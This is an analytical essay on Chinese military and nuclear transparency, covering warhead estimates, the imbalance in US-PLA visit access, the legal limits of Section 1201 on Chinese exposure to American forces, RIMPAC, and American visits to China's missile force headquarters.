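The Pentagon put China's nuclear stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020, above 400 in 2022 and above 600 in 2024. In its report of 23 December 2025, it said the total had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 as production slowed, but that China was still on track to have more than 1,000 by 2030. SIPRI's estimate rose from about 600 warheads in January 2025 to about 620 a year later. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) also estimate about 620 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*.

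These figures support each other less than they seem to. Kristensen and Korda wrote the SIPRI chapter and lead the team behind the other estimate. That team cannot reproduce the Pentagon's total from the forces it can observe unless it assigns up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. Korda has also not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm the Pentagon's assessment that more than 100 of those silos contain missiles, though he acknowledges that the Pentagon may have other intelligence.

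American forecasts have been wrong before. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 460 nuclear weapons by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon announced that year.

It is much clearer that China's arsenal is growing than how large it is. In 2021, researchers outside government used commercial satellite images to identify three silo fields with room for up to 320 missiles. Chinese officials have called American claims about the build-up exaggerated, but they have barely acknowledged the fields and have offered no total of their own.

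Foreigners know far more about Chinese nuclear forces than they did a few decades ago. Some of this knowledge comes from parade videos and Chinese strategic writings, and much of it comes from satellites. The PLA has standardised the layout of its bases, which makes them easier to recognise from above. China's government deserves little credit for the satellite discoveries, so a test of its openness should exclude them.

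The clearest case of China disclosing less than it used to is its stock of separated plutonium, which it has not reported to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. China is building two fast-breeder reactors, which it says are for civilian use. By some estimates, they could produce more than 330 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at Wu Riqiang's figure of 4 kg each. Some experts doubt that anybody would choose such reactors to make weapons material, because they are inefficient at it. Regular reports would help outsiders judge who is right.

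Other nuclear powers have also become more secretive. Britain used to publish its warhead numbers, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads and said it would stop giving figures. The last treaty that produced public data on American and Russian deployments expired in February 2026. Kristensen and Korda see a general decline in openness among nuclear-armed states. An arms race may therefore explain some of China's behaviour better than anything particular to China, because governments that are adding weapons see less to gain from publishing totals.

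### The citizens' right to know

Chinese writers have also argued for openness on domestic grounds. In 2007 Luo Yuan, a major general at the Academy of Military Sciences, defended low transparency as a way for weaker states to protect themselves. But in 2009 he spoke of the Chinese people's "right to know" how their government spends money on the military, and added that awareness of military achievements would nurture patriotism.

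Liu Xiao argued for greater military openness in Global Times in July 2010. The newspaper described Liu as a Beijing military scholar, though Kardon suspected that the name might be a PLA officer's pseudonym. Liu complained that ordinary Chinese had less access to their own army than foreign officials, journalists and Hong Kong residents did. He cited foreign examples, the PLA's history as a people's army and existing regulations that called for openness. Kardon read the article as an attempt to build support for military spending after budget growth had slowed.

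A right to know could mean that citizens can judge whether the army spends their money well, for which they need accounts and probably some way to question the people who wrote them. It could also mean parades and open days at barracks, intended to make citizens feel proud. Luo mentioned spending, but the official version was closer to the second meaning. Hu Changming, then the defence ministry's spokesman, said the main aim of military openness was to improve the masses' understanding of national defence.

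The secrecy also hampers Chinese scholars. Kiselycznyk and Saunders noticed that Chinese academics who discussed China's nuclear weapons always cited Western estimates, because their own government released none. In 2010 the Pentagon's annual report, which Chinese officials regularly denounced, was the most detailed and current account of Chinese forces from any government.

### Why the secrecy has lasted

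Chinese officials could reply that China is still the weaker side. Its roughly 620 warheads are about a sixth of the American stockpile of around 3,700 (Breaking Defense, 2025). The government said in its 2019 white paper that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries", and in 2025 it was still comparing its military spending with America's. Kiselycznyk and Saunders thought Japan, South Korea, India and Australia were already the fairer comparison by 2010. But the United States might threaten to destroy China's nuclear forces, which none of those countries could do.

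This explanation works well for the silos. Satellites have shown where they are, but not which ones hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has produced about 150 warheads for 320 silos, roughly half of what it will need. If Beijing doesn't say which silos are full, an attacker has to aim at all of them.

The argument that weakness justifies secrecy is less convincing for service budgets and plutonium stocks, which don't reveal where missiles are. It also gives China no obvious date for opening up, because a government that compares itself with the strongest military in the world can keep calling itself weak for decades.

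Bureaucratic habit explains some of the repetition. Different organisations probably draft the chapters of a defence white paper and officials then vet them, so reusing an approved sentence is safer than writing a new one. The budget sections barely changed over the six editions that Kiselycznyk and Saunders read. But habit can't explain the interruptions, because publishing a white paper every two years and reporting plutonium were both routine. Somebody presumably decided to stop, or at least failed to approve the next paper or report.

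Party control of information fits a wider range of facts. It would explain why the 2008 white paper left out the unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang, why Chinese citizens had less access than some foreigners, and why several democracies scored better than China whether they were strong or weak. It may also apply to corruption. The Pentagon linked corrupt purchasing to faulty lids on missile silos, and more open accounts might expose similar failures. However, faulty lids are also a military weakness, so the PLA would have reason to hide them even if the party didn't mind the embarrassment. The party was also in charge both when the white papers were improving and when they stopped, so its control can explain why there is so much secrecy but not why the amount has changed.

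China's conduct since 2009 looks most like selective display, showing what may impress an opponent and withholding what would let the opponent verify it. A PLA strategy text from 2005 lists military reviews, joint exercises and visits as ways to deter. In July 2010 a Global Times editorial praised naval drills in the East China Sea under the headline "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence". The PLA was similarly selective about two missile launches in 2024. In September it fired an intercontinental missile from Hainan Island into the Pacific, after notifying several governments. In December, according to Korda, it fired several in quick succession from a training centre into western China, and hardly anyone reported it publicly.

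Selective display also fits the Chinese argument about strength and weakness, which implies that a country partway between the two would show off its best weapons and keep quiet about the rest. On this reading, Kardon was right that China would show more as it grew stronger, but that did not mean it would let others count its weapons. He doubted that selective display deters very well, because a rehearsed display doesn't prove that the weapons work.

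## Who has been shown what in visits between the two militaries?

Visits let foreign officers see the PLA more closely than parades do and ask questions, and the host usually expects similar access in return. In the 1990s and 2000s, American officers saw more of the PLA than the Pentagon sometimes admitted, including a few of its better units. But they hardly ever saw unscripted Chinese training, although Chinese officers had watched unscripted American training.

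### How the two sides arrange a visit

Many visits are first listed in a yearly programme. In early 1999 the Washington Times disclosed a Pentagon "game plan" for that year's exchanges with China, and a spokesman confirmed that the programme had existed for years, according to Kan. It included events for Chinese officers from logistics, purchasing, quartermaster and chemical units, and a congressman complained that these would help the PLA modernise.

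The programme for 2000 illustrates the usual mix of visits. The Department of Defense's *Military-to-Military Exchanges with the People's Liberation Army* lists three high-level visits in each direction. Seven American professional delegations, mostly from military colleges, went to China, and four Chinese ones came to the United States. American ships called at Qingdao, and Chinese ships called at Hawaii and Seattle.

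Once the two sides have agreed on a delegation, the visitors ask to see particular places, and the host can accept, refuse or offer a substitute. Limited time narrows the choice further. Pollpeter (2004), in *U.S.-China Security Management*, a study by the think tank RAND for the US Air Force, found that American delegations often had time only for bases near Beijing or near a tourist attraction, such as the terracotta warriors at Xi'an. The PLA also dealt with each delegation separately, so it could take a new group to a base that several earlier groups had already seen.

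The host controls the programme during a base visit. Officers from the PLA's Foreign Affairs Office monitored briefings, which made the briefers more guarded. Chinese briefers gave approximate numbers of troops and weapons, while American ones usually gave exact figures. At meals the Americans and Chinese sometimes sat at different tables. Much of this comes from anonymous interviews by RAND, so it is hard to check, but no interviewee seems to have disputed that the PLA revealed less.

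American hosts were sometimes generous in what they showed Chinese officers. General Fu Quanyou, the PLA's chief of the general staff, toured the United States from 3 to 13 August 1997. He visited West Point, watched a live-fire demonstration at Fort Bragg, saw an aircraft carrier, met the defence secretary and the national security adviser, and spent two days in meetings at Pacific Command. In late 1998 Major General Dong Wancai spent most of a two-week trip studying how the United States trains officers. He visited university programmes at Campbell, South Carolina, Colorado and Princeton, as well as two of the service academies. This gave him several chances to ask the same question and compare the answers.

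Americans often prepared less carefully. When Lieutenant General Wu Quanxu came in July 1997, the Pentagon recorded that the Chinese wanted to learn about American joint organisation and training. Pacific Command's stated aims were to build personal relationships, demonstrate American prowess and help Wu understand how the command worked, but not to learn about the PLA. RAND heard that American delegations to China also went without being told what to ask, and that many wrote no report when they returned. Some were led by senior officers who retired a few months later, and the service lost what they knew.

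The host chooses the sites, so a country that has shown a lot cannot make the other show as much on the return visit, even though that visit is supposed to make the exchange equal.

### Requests that the hosts refused

In 1998 the chief of staff of the US Air Force asked to fly in an Su-27, a Russian-designed fighter. He also asked to see how Chinese units were absorbing the aircraft and to hear about the F-10, a fighter China was developing. The PLA refused all three requests. That year it also took Defense Secretary Cohen to what Wortzel called a "hollow shell" instead of the national command centre.

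The request to see Su-27 units may have been more sensitive than the request for a flight. Foreigners could learn about the aircraft from other countries that flew it, but they had to visit a Chinese unit to see how well Chinese pilots and mechanics handled it.

In 1998 the PLA asked to follow the 3rd Infantry Division and the 82nd Airborne Division through an exercise at the National Training Center, the US Army's site for large mock battles in the California desert. Chinese officers had been there in 1985, 1994 and 1997, but this time they asked for closer access than other countries received. Army officials reportedly objected that the PLA would learn how to fight better and was unlikely to offer similar access in return. Kan reports that they felt pressure from Cohen and Admiral Joseph Prueher, who ran Pacific Command, to agree. On 17 March 1999 the Pentagon announced that it had refused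 the request.

It also refused to let Chinese observers attend Red Flag, an air combat exercise in Nevada, that year. Each military had now turned the other down, but according to RAND, the PLA had already seen unscripted training at both places and at a Marine Corps exercise. The Americans were still asking for a first look at anything comparable. Congress limited Chinese access by law that October, so later American refusals were not always the Pentagon's choice.

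The pattern continued in the 2000s. In 2005 the PLA would not let Americans observe its large joint exercise with Russia. Pacific Command nevertheless invited Chinese observers to a June 2006 exercise off Guam with three aircraft carriers. When China and Russia exercised together again in 2007, the Americans received no invitation in return.

The PLA opened some training to foreigners. In August 2003 it invited 27 observers from the United States and other countries to an exercise at its largest training base, in Inner Mongolia, which no foreigner had seen before. A year later seven observers from France, Germany, Britain and Mexico attended a landing exercise in Guangdong. No Americans attended, and it isn't clear whether the PLA had invited any.

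Two events in April 2014 illustrate how hard it is to compare what each side shows the other. The Obama administration briefed Chinese military leaders on the Pentagon's emerging cyber doctrine and expected a similar briefing from them. China did not provide one, according to The Strategist. But the PLA granted Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel's request to see the *Liaoning*, its aircraft carrier, and let him walk on the flight deck.

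The Americans had explained some of their doctrine, while the Chinese had shown an aircraft carrier. One would expect officials who put openness about intentions first to explain doctrine too. China would have given up less by holding a cyber briefing than by opening its missile bases to a tour, and the briefing would have put that principle into practice. China probably chose to show the carrier because it impressed visitors, whereas a frank account of cyber doctrine might have alarmed them.

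### Fifty-one units and seventy-one

RAND made the most detailed public count of visits. It found that American delegations saw 51 PLA units between 1993 and 1999. It reported that Chinese delegations saw 73 American units between 1994 and 1999, but its table has only 71 entries, and five of these repeat a name that appears elsewhere in the table, such as The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina.

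The two periods also differ by a year, but this matters very little because starting the count in 1994 removes only one Chinese unit, an air force engineering college in Xi'an.

| | Americans in China | Chinese in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Period that RAND covers | 1993–1999 | 1994–1999 |
| Units in RAND's table | 51 | 71 |
| Units from 1994 on, without repeated names | 50 | 66 |
| Visits over the whole period | at least 81 | 137 |

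RAND listed the years in which Americans saw each Chinese unit, but not how many times they visited each year. The figure of 81 counts each of those years as one visit, so the real total could be a good deal higher. On these numbers, Chinese officers saw about a third more units than American officers did. The gap is noticeable but much smaller than one would expect from the American complaint.

The data also have gaps. RAND relied on a Pentagon report to Congress, which seems to be the *Congressional Report on Past Military-to-Military Contacts with the People's Republic of China*. In a memo forwarding that document, an official admitted that the data were incomplete because documentation was often unavailable. A draft list of Chinese sites kept with the memo has more than 60 entries, including a Shanghai shipyard and a petrochemical company that are not in RAND's table, so the total depends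 partly on what counts as a unit.

A count also treats every unit as equally informative. Seventeen of the 51 Chinese entries are colleges, schools or academies, and others include a military museum, a fuel depot and a warehouse for vehicle parts. On the American side, the officer-training programme at Princeton counts for as much as Fort Bragg. An officer may learn more from a morning with a combat unit in training than from visits to five colleges, or he may learn nothing from it because he doesn't know what to look for.

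American officers complained that the PLA kept taking them to the same places, but the US military also took Chinese delegations to the same places repeatedly. They went to Pacific Command 12 times, the National Defense University in Washington 10 times and West Point eight times, together more than a fifth of the 137 visits. Some of this repetition was reasonable, because Pacific Command ran much of the relationship and Chinese generals had business there.

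### Were they all showcase units?

In its 2002 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon claimed that since the 1980s American delegations had seen only showcase units, never advanced or operational ones. A showcase unit is prepared for visitors and does not represent the rest of the host's forces. RAND thought the claim was inaccurate. Americans had visited the 9th Air Division, which flew a late-model Chinese fighter, and one of the PLA's two active marine brigades. They had also visited the air force's test centre at Cangzhou, which tried out new aircraft and devised tactics for them.

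RAND also pointed to visits to more poorly equipped units, such as the 179th and 196th infantry divisions. These visits are weaker evidence, because a division with old equipment can still be well practised at receiving foreigners. Americans went to Yangcun, where the 196th was stationed, in 1994, 1995 and 1997.

The Pentagon changed its wording in 2003. It still said that Americans saw only showcase units and no advanced ones, but it replaced "operational units" with "operational training or realistic exercises". The claim about training and exercises is much harder to refute, and RAND largely agreed with it. RAND reported that Americans had attended only one PLA exercise, in November 2000, and that people disagreed about whether it was staged.

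Former attachés gave similar accounts. Dennis Blasko, who served in Beijing from 1992 to 1995, saw many drills by showcase units but no unscripted training, according to Kan. When General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited the PLA's airborne troops in May 1997, they showed him what Wortzel described as a highly scripted routine. American hosts also staged demonstrations, including the one at Fort Bragg, but Chinese officers had seen unscripted American training as well.

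Kan's list of places and weapons that the PLA opened to foreigners for the first time has 17 entries between 1995 and 2014. Up to 2005 they are mostly headquarters, control centres, bases and a school. From 2006 they include weapons, starting with the FB-7 fighter-bomber that year. The Su-27, the T-99 tank, a Song-class submarine and a new destroyer followed in 2007, and the *Liaoning* in 2014.

Americans saw the Su-27 nine years after the PLA had refused to let an American general fly in it. This fits the idea that China shows more hardware as the hardware improves, but it doesn't suggest that China had become more willing to let foreigners judge how well its troops used the equipment.

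A few of these "firsts" may not have been firsts. Kan dates first access to the satellite control centre in Xi'an to 1995, but RAND records Americans there in 1993 and 1994. Kan gives 2003 for Zhanjiang, the home port of the South Sea Fleet, while RAND lists visits to the fleet's headquarters in 1995 and to the naval base in 1997. Their dates for a school for tank engineers conflict in the same way. The later visitors may have seen different buildings, or the hosts may have told them they were the first because that is an easy way to make guests feel they have received something valuable.

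### What the visits achieved

One question in the American debate over visits is whether they helped the PLA to fight. Wortzel (1999), in *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China*, drew on what he saw as an attaché and at the US Army War College. He watched American officers explain to Chinese air force personnel how to coordinate civilian air traffic with low-level bombing and air refuelling. At another training centre, the Army showed Chinese visitors how to coordinate air operations.

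Wortzel's most convincing example is a computer simulation of battlefield command. An American general gave it to the PLA in 1988, over the objections of American diplomats, and Wortzel wrote that a Chinese command college was still using it to teach future division commanders. A college can use software for years, unlike a briefing, which a visitor may forget or misunderstand.

How much the PLA learned from looking and asking is less clear. The Pentagon published a great deal about its methods, and before September 2001 most of its joint doctrine was on the internet. RAND thought much of what the PLA knew about American logistics probably came from such publications. But officers on one Chinese delegation asked their hosts to name the most prominent logistics problems facing the US Army. A frank answer would have helped the PLA avoid the same problems or exploit them in a war.

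Chinese officials are open about wanting to learn from foreign armed forces. The government's 2004 defence white paper said that the PLA draws on their experience to modernise, according to RUSI's *China's Foreign Military Relations*. RAND concluded that contacts between the two militaries had harmed American security "to a limited extent", but neither RAND nor Wortzel could show how much of the PLA's improvement came from them.

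What the Americans learned is even harder to assess, because much of it is classified. Allen and McVadon, the former attachés who defended the exchanges, recommended regular face-to-face contact over many years. RAND's interviewees gave examples of useful information from visits, but RAND could not judge their value in a public report. In one modest example that it did publish, officers from the Naval War College found out that the Chinese had several schools of thought about how technology was changing war. They could probably have learned this from Chinese journals, though a busy officer who would never read one may still benefit from hearing it in person.

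Visits were also meant to create personal ties that would help in an emergency, but they have a poor record of doing so. Prueher had built relationships with Chinese officers while he ran Pacific Command. In April 2001, when he was ambassador in Beijing, none of them would take his calls after the EP-3 collision, though he did reach his usual contact at the Foreign Ministry late that day. RAND's explanation is that senior PLA officers survive by following official policy, so talking to an American in a crisis puts their careers at risk. If that is right, more socializing would not have made much difference.

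The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Schriver criticised the exchanges but still found senior-level talks helpful, even if they consisted mostly of talking points. He also saw some value in letting younger Chinese officers experience American society. Wortzel wanted a security dialogue on subjects such as Taiwan, Korea and missile sales. Allen and McVadon, for their part, wanted the programme to exclude anything that would improve the PLA's ability to fight.

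Nearly everybody accepted talks, and they disagreed mainly about whether the two militaries should show each other their bases, equipment and training. RAND was closer to the sceptics on this. Pollpeter recommended dialogue, information gathering and limited cooperation, and judged that lower-level facility visits were less likely to be effective.

RAND also suggested that the best way to handle reciprocity was to stop treating it as an issue. The 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses had similarly warned that using reciprocity to measure progress was sure to lead to disappointment. These objections have some merit, since neither side can say how many visits to tank schools equal one visit to an aircraft carrier. But dropping reciprocity altogether would remove the most obvious reason for the PLA to show anything it would prefer to hide.

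A more useful test might be whether a delegation learned something it had set out to learn. By that standard, the United States was to blame for some of the disappointment, because many of its delegations had not set out to learn anything in particular. The Pentagon's report on exchanges in 2000 is consistent with this. Its officials recorded at some length Chinese questions about new weapons, joint doctrine, officer recruitment and missile defence, but did not identify any question as one an American had asked.

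### Who travels, and where

Senior American defence officials have visited China more often than their Chinese counterparts have visited the United States. Kan's table of senior visits between 1994 and 2014 lists 14 trips to China by defence secretaries and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and six trips to the United States by Chinese defence ministers and vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission. Including the Chinese chiefs of the general staff, at least three of whom visited the United States in those years, narrows the gap but does not close it. The Americans still complained that they saw less on their visits than the Chinese did.

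This may be partly because the PLA had other priorities. Steven Li (2009), in a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, found that most Chinese military diplomacy took place within Asia, because the PLA could not yet project much power beyond it. Chinese and Russian troops also exercised together in 2005 and 2007, which exposes far more than a base tour does. This fits Chen Zhou's claim that the PLA opens up to those it already trusts, although the PLA also had more to gain from Russia, which was selling it submarines and fighters.

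Recent contact with the United States, including the 2026 meetings, has been mostly talks. If Admiral Paparo makes the trip to China now under discussion, the PLA will have to decide whether to show him a unit and whether to let him watch it train.

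## What does American law forbid Chinese officers to see?

The Pentagon must plan Chinese officers' visits to the United States within limits that Congress set in October 1999. Section 1201 of the law lists twelve areas of military activity, including nuclear operations and advanced logistics. The defence secretary may not authorise a contact that would create a security risk by giving the PLA inappropriate exposure to any of them. Congress did not define "inappropriate", so the law forbids less outright than the list suggests, and much depends on who is secretary.

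### Where the law came from

Wortzel, the former attaché, gave the usual explanation in December 1999, that Congress acted once it became clear that China had obtained American nuclear weapons technology through espionage. Earlier that year a House select committee had published the Cox Report on Chinese spying. Tom DeLay, a Texas Republican and the House majority whip, then proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that became the basis of section 1201.

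The Washington Times (2011) gave a different origin for the law. It reported that a visiting Chinese officer in the late 1990s learned where a key weakness in American aircraft carriers was, and that months later American intelligence agencies saw China buy guided torpedoes from Russia.

The torpedo story fits the law better than the spy story does. Limits on official visits would not have stopped a spy in a nuclear weapons laboratory, and section 1201 mentions only Defense Department laboratories, while the nuclear weapons laboratories belong to the Energy Department. But the evidence for the torpedo story is thin. The newspaper wrote only that the purchase "appeared linked" to the visit, and China was already buying aircraft, submarines and missiles from Russia in those years.

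The spy scandal may simply have won votes for limits that critics of the exchanges already wanted. Representative Dana Rohrabacher, who later described himself as one of the law's initiators, had complained to the Pentagon about its exchange programme in March 1999, two months before the Cox Report came out.

### The test and the twelve areas

A contact breaks the law if it would "create a national security risk due to an inappropriate exposure" to at least one listed area. The law, printed in a note in Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the US Code, doesn't define the risk or the exposure. A contact that involves nuclear operations is therefore not automatically unlawful, because someone has to decide that the exposure would be inappropriate and would create a risk.

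The groups and examples below are illustrations and have no legal force.

| Group | Areas in the law | What a visitor might ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting far from home | Force projection; advanced logistics | How an airborne division packs and leaves for a war abroad |
| Fighting together | Advanced combined-arms and joint combat; joint warfighting experiments and other work on transforming warfare | A trial of a new way to link ships and aircraft |
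| Weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear operations; chemical and biological defence and related capabilities | A missile crew's launch drill |
| Watching and space | Surveillance and reconnaissance; military space operations | A satellite control room |
| Technology and secrets | Arms sales or transfers of military technology; classified or restricted information; access to a Defense Department laboratory | A restricted manual, or a prototype sensor |
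| Anything left over | Other advanced capabilities | Whatever is advanced and falls outside the other eleven |

Combined-arms combat uses infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft together, and joint combat involves more than one service. Wortzel thought the PLA was then trying to acquire capabilities in several of these areas, such as the logistics to send forces abroad and keep them supplied.

Much of the list concerns operations, so a general discussion of nuclear policy probably falls outside it, because explaining why a country has nuclear weapons doesn't reveal how its crews handle them. Laboratories are the only kind of place Congress named, and a visitor to one could see a weapon years before any unit received it.

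These restrictions do not apply to search-and-rescue or humanitarian operations and exercises. American and Chinese crews can practise flying aid to an earthquake zone, even though flying troops to a war over the same route would count as force projection.

### One visit, step by step

Suppose six PLA supply officers ask to spend two days at a US Army depot. Section 1201 applies because the visit is a contact between two militaries, and the exception doesn't cover it because it is a tour rather than a relief exercise. Pentagon officials therefore compare the programme with the list. A warehouse walk and a lecture on training clerks probably involve nothing on the list, but a demonstration of the software that routes ammunition to a division overseas involves advanced logistics and perhaps force projection.

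That doesn't settle whether the officers may see the software. The secretary, or an official acting for him, has to judge how much they would gain from it. He could reasonably allow the demonstration if the Army has already published a full description, but he would have to refuse if the screen would show how much ammunition American forces keep in Japan. The visit would probably go ahead without the software, though a more cautious secretary could cancel the visit and a more relaxed one might approve the whole programme.

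The two sides could also replace the tour with a rehearsal for delivering food and tents after an earthquake. The twelve areas would no longer restrict the visit, but other secrecy rules would still protect the ammunition figures.

### Who checks

Congress originally required the secretary to certify by 31 December each year whether any contact had broken the law. He also had to report each year on past and planned contacts and on what each side expected to gain. The 2006 edition of the US Code sets out these duties in full under *Military-to-military contacts and comparable activities* (2006). Congress also ordered a one-time report on the sites each side had refused to show the other and on any part visiting Chinese generals had played in the Tiananmen killings.

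Congress required the annual report to summarise the questions that Chinese participants asked, but not those that Americans asked. This is probably why the Department of Defense identified no American questions in its account of the 2000 exchanges, so the omission is weaker evidence of poor preparation than it first appears.

The secretary certifies the legality of contacts he has authorised himself, which is an obvious flaw. Kan suggested that somebody more objective might decide, such as the Pentagon's technology security agency. The one-time report was due in March 2000 but reached Congress in January 2001. The public could not always check for itself, because Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's reports of 2002, 2003 and 2005 were classified.

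An early dispute shows how hard it is to prove a violation. In December 2001 Rohrabacher and Senator Bob Smith wrote to Rumsfeld that the Clinton administration had broken the law by letting the PLA visit the Joint Forces Command in August 2000. The command, in Virginia, ran joint warfighting experiments, which are on the list. But a tour of its headquarters was unlawful only if it exposed something inappropriately, so the charge depends on what the visitors saw and heard.

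Section 1201 also doesn't limit whom the Pentagon may meet. In January 2000 Defense Secretary Cohen and other officials held talks with Lieutenant General Xiong Guangkai, whose duties included intelligence. A press report from the time in USC's *Exchange Database* describes the talks as the first test of the new law. Wortzel had wanted the Pentagon to shun Xiong because he had supervised an officer who arranged illegal donations to the Democratic Party.

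Congress had amended the section twice by August 2025, the date of the Government Publishing Office's authenticated copy. The amendments changed only the reporting and certification requirements, leaving the test, the twelve areas and the exception as they were in 1999. In 2009 Congress moved the report on contacts into the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, and in 2011 it moved the certification there too. Kan wrote that the final 2011 bill dropped the House's repeal of the separate certification, but section 1066 of *112th Congress Public Law 81* contains the same repeal.

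A September 2025 House bill would modify and extend the annual report, according to The Lobby News' *To amend the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (2025). If Congress let the report lapse, the certification would presumably lapse too, but the limits on contacts would remain.

### The Chinese navy at RIMPAC

The RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii is a good example of how officials apply the law, because the PLA asked to take part. In June 2012 Chinese officers asked Admiral Samuel Locklear, then head of Pacific Command, why their navy had not been invited. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the PLA would not send senior people to the annual meeting of defence ministers in Singapore. Even so, by September Defense Secretary Leon Panetta had invited the Chinese navy to the 2014 exercise.

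Kan lists at least five kinds of drill that the US Navy opened to it:

- surface warfare, but only gunnery
- action against piracy
- disaster relief and military medicine
- search and rescue
- diving and salvage, including work with explosives

The relief and rescue drills clearly fell under the exception. The other drills had to pass the ordinary test, which may be why the surface warfare drill went no further than gunnery, which navies have practised for centuries. China sent a destroyer, a frigate, a supply ship and a hospital ship. Its navy also asked for training in dropping troops from a helicopter to board a ship whose crew resists, but the Americans refused. Troops with that training could fight pirates but also seize merchant ships in a blockade of Taiwan.

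China sent a fifth ship to collect intelligence, and it stayed outside Hawaii's territorial sea. Section 1201 did not apply to it, because the law limits what American hosts may show, not what a foreign ship can collect from international waters. The United States was also in a weak position to object, because its own surveillance ships do the same off China.

Congress was divided, but most members did not want to keep China out of military exercises. In July 2013 the House voted 286 to 137 against a ban on funding exercises that included the PLA. In December 2014 the armed services committees agreed on wording that both China and Taiwan should have the chance to join the disaster relief parts of future exercises.

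American officials did not hold themselves and their allies to the same standard, though. In November 2014 the US Air Force spent $350,000 to send a C-17 transport aircraft to an air show in Zhuhai, in southern China, despite concerns in the Defense and State departments. It kept the aircraft on the ground. Washington had objected when South Korea wanted to take its T-50 trainers, which contain American technology, to China.

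The Chinese navy returned to RIMPAC in 2016. In 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis withdrew its invitation because China had put weapons on islands in the South China Sea. China had also landed an H-6K bomber on Woody Island, according to The Diplomat's *US 2019 Defense Bill Calls for Public Reporting on China's Militarization Activities* (2018).

Congress then put the exclusion into that year's defence act. Before China can return, the defence secretary must certify that it has stopped all land reclamation in the South China Sea, removed all weapons from the reclaimed sites and taken consistent steps for four years to stabilise the region. The last condition is so subjective that The Diplomat considered the ban long-term in practice. It also noted that Congress had never before excluded a country from RIMPAC by law. But Taiwan Sentinel's *The 2019 National Defense Authorization Act* points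 out that the secretary can also lift the ban with a national security waiver.

The 2018 ban on China joining RIMPAC has a different purpose from section 1201. Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the ban, told the Washington Examiner that "we do military exercises with our friends, not our potential adversaries" (*China faces ban from joint war games in Pacific Rim*). Section 1201 allowed a Chinese hospital ship to join a relief drill because its crew would learn little of military value, but the 2018 law keeps the same ship out of RIMPAC because of what China has built on distant reefs, regardless of what the crew could learn.

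In July 2025 Representative Andy Ogles proposed going further in an amendment to a spending bill. *Amendment to H.R. 4016, as Reported* (Ogles 2025) would forbid using any of the bill's money to invite the PLA to RIMPAC or support its participation, and it contains no waiver.

### Does the law explain the unequal access?

In *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military* (Zhou 2015), Zhou Bo, an honorary fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, explained why the PLA objects to section 1201. He wrote that nothing else had done as much lasting harm to the military relationship. He also thought the law had failed, because the PLA had grown stronger anyway through its own arms industry and drills, and through exercises with Russia.

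His best point is that the Americans apply the law selectively. They stress the secretary's discretion when they want to learn about Chinese nuclear, space or cyber forces, and cite Congress when the PLA asks to see something they would rather not show. The law's test is so vague that this is easy to do, and the accusation is hard to disprove.

Zhou is less reliable on the text of the law. He says the secretary has "waiver authority", but section 1201 has no waiver. He is describing the secretary's decision that an exchange is not inappropriate, which is the ordinary test. He also presents a joint relief exercise on Hainan as an example of the Pentagon risking a violation, although the law expressly exempts such exercises.

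Zhou and American officials disagree about how much the law prevents. Zhou argues that strictly observing it would leave no significant exchanges. Admiral Robert Willard, then head of Pacific Command, told a House committee in January 2010 that no current exchange came near the limit, and said Defense Secretary Gates agreed. Both claims could be true if officials had planned a modest programme to stay well within the law. Willard did not say in his testimony how many proposals his staff dropped before anybody had to rule on them.

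Section 1201 can't have caused the Chinese refusals of 1998, since Congress passed it a year later. If anything, the law should have narrowed the gap in access, because American hosts could no longer show as much.

But section 1201 does little to address the American complaint about reciprocity, because it doesn't link what the Pentagon may show to what the PLA has shown. If China opened a missile base and asked to see an American one in return, the secretary would have to apply the same test as if China had opened nothing. A rule that let the Pentagon match whatever China opened would give the PLA a reason to open more. Section 1201 is meant to keep visits from helping the PLA fight, and it may make reciprocity harder by limiting what the Americans can offer.

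The law has been useful to both sides as a bargaining point. Zhou says that Chinese officers can embarrass Americans who ask for nuclear, space or cyber talks by replying that American law makes such subjects "inappropriate". That reply is a debating trick, since the law covers nuclear and space operations rather than talks about policy, and doesn't list cyber by name. The PLA also joined RIMPAC twice while section 1201 was in force, so the law did not keep it away from an exercise it wanted to attend.

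American officials can use the law to refuse a request without giving offence, and some have considered offering to relax it in exchange for Chinese concessions. Admiral William Fallon raised the idea of relaxing it in talks with Congress in 2006, but Richard Lawless opposed any change the next year. In 2014 Dempsey suggested that Congress might loosen the limits, depending on how engagement with the PLA went, including at RIMPAC, but in 2018 Congress added the RIMPAC ban. Zhou predicted in 2015 that violations would multiply until nobody could uphold the act, but all twelve areas were still in the US Code in 2025.

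## What came of the visits to China's missile force headquarters?

Between 2005 and 2011 the PLA received two American defence secretaries and a congressional delegation at the headquarters of the Second Artillery, its missile force. The Americans met the commander and discussed China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. They hoped he would visit STRATCOM in Nebraska in return, and that the two militaries would begin regular talks on nuclear strategy. He almost certainly never went, and official nuclear talks have been rare.

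### The first visit, October 2005

Three months before the first visit, Major General Zhu Chenghu, a dean at the PLA's National Defense University, alarmed Washington with remarks to reporters. He said China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the Americans aimed missiles at its territory, which in his view included Chinese ships and aircraft. He warned that the Americans might lose hundreds of cities. According to Kan, he also said that China's no-first-use pledge covered only countries without nuclear weapons and that China could change it.

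Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld visited the missile force's headquarters at Qinghe, north of Beijing, on 19 October 2005. The force's commander, General Jing Zhiyuan, told him that no foreigner had entered it in its 39-year history. The Associated Press reported that the guest book Rumsfeld signed was otherwise empty. Jing disavowed Zhu's threat, promised that China would not use nuclear weapons first, and said it was "completely groundless" to claim that China was targeting any country. His operations chief then presented slides on the force's structure and training but gave no missile numbers.

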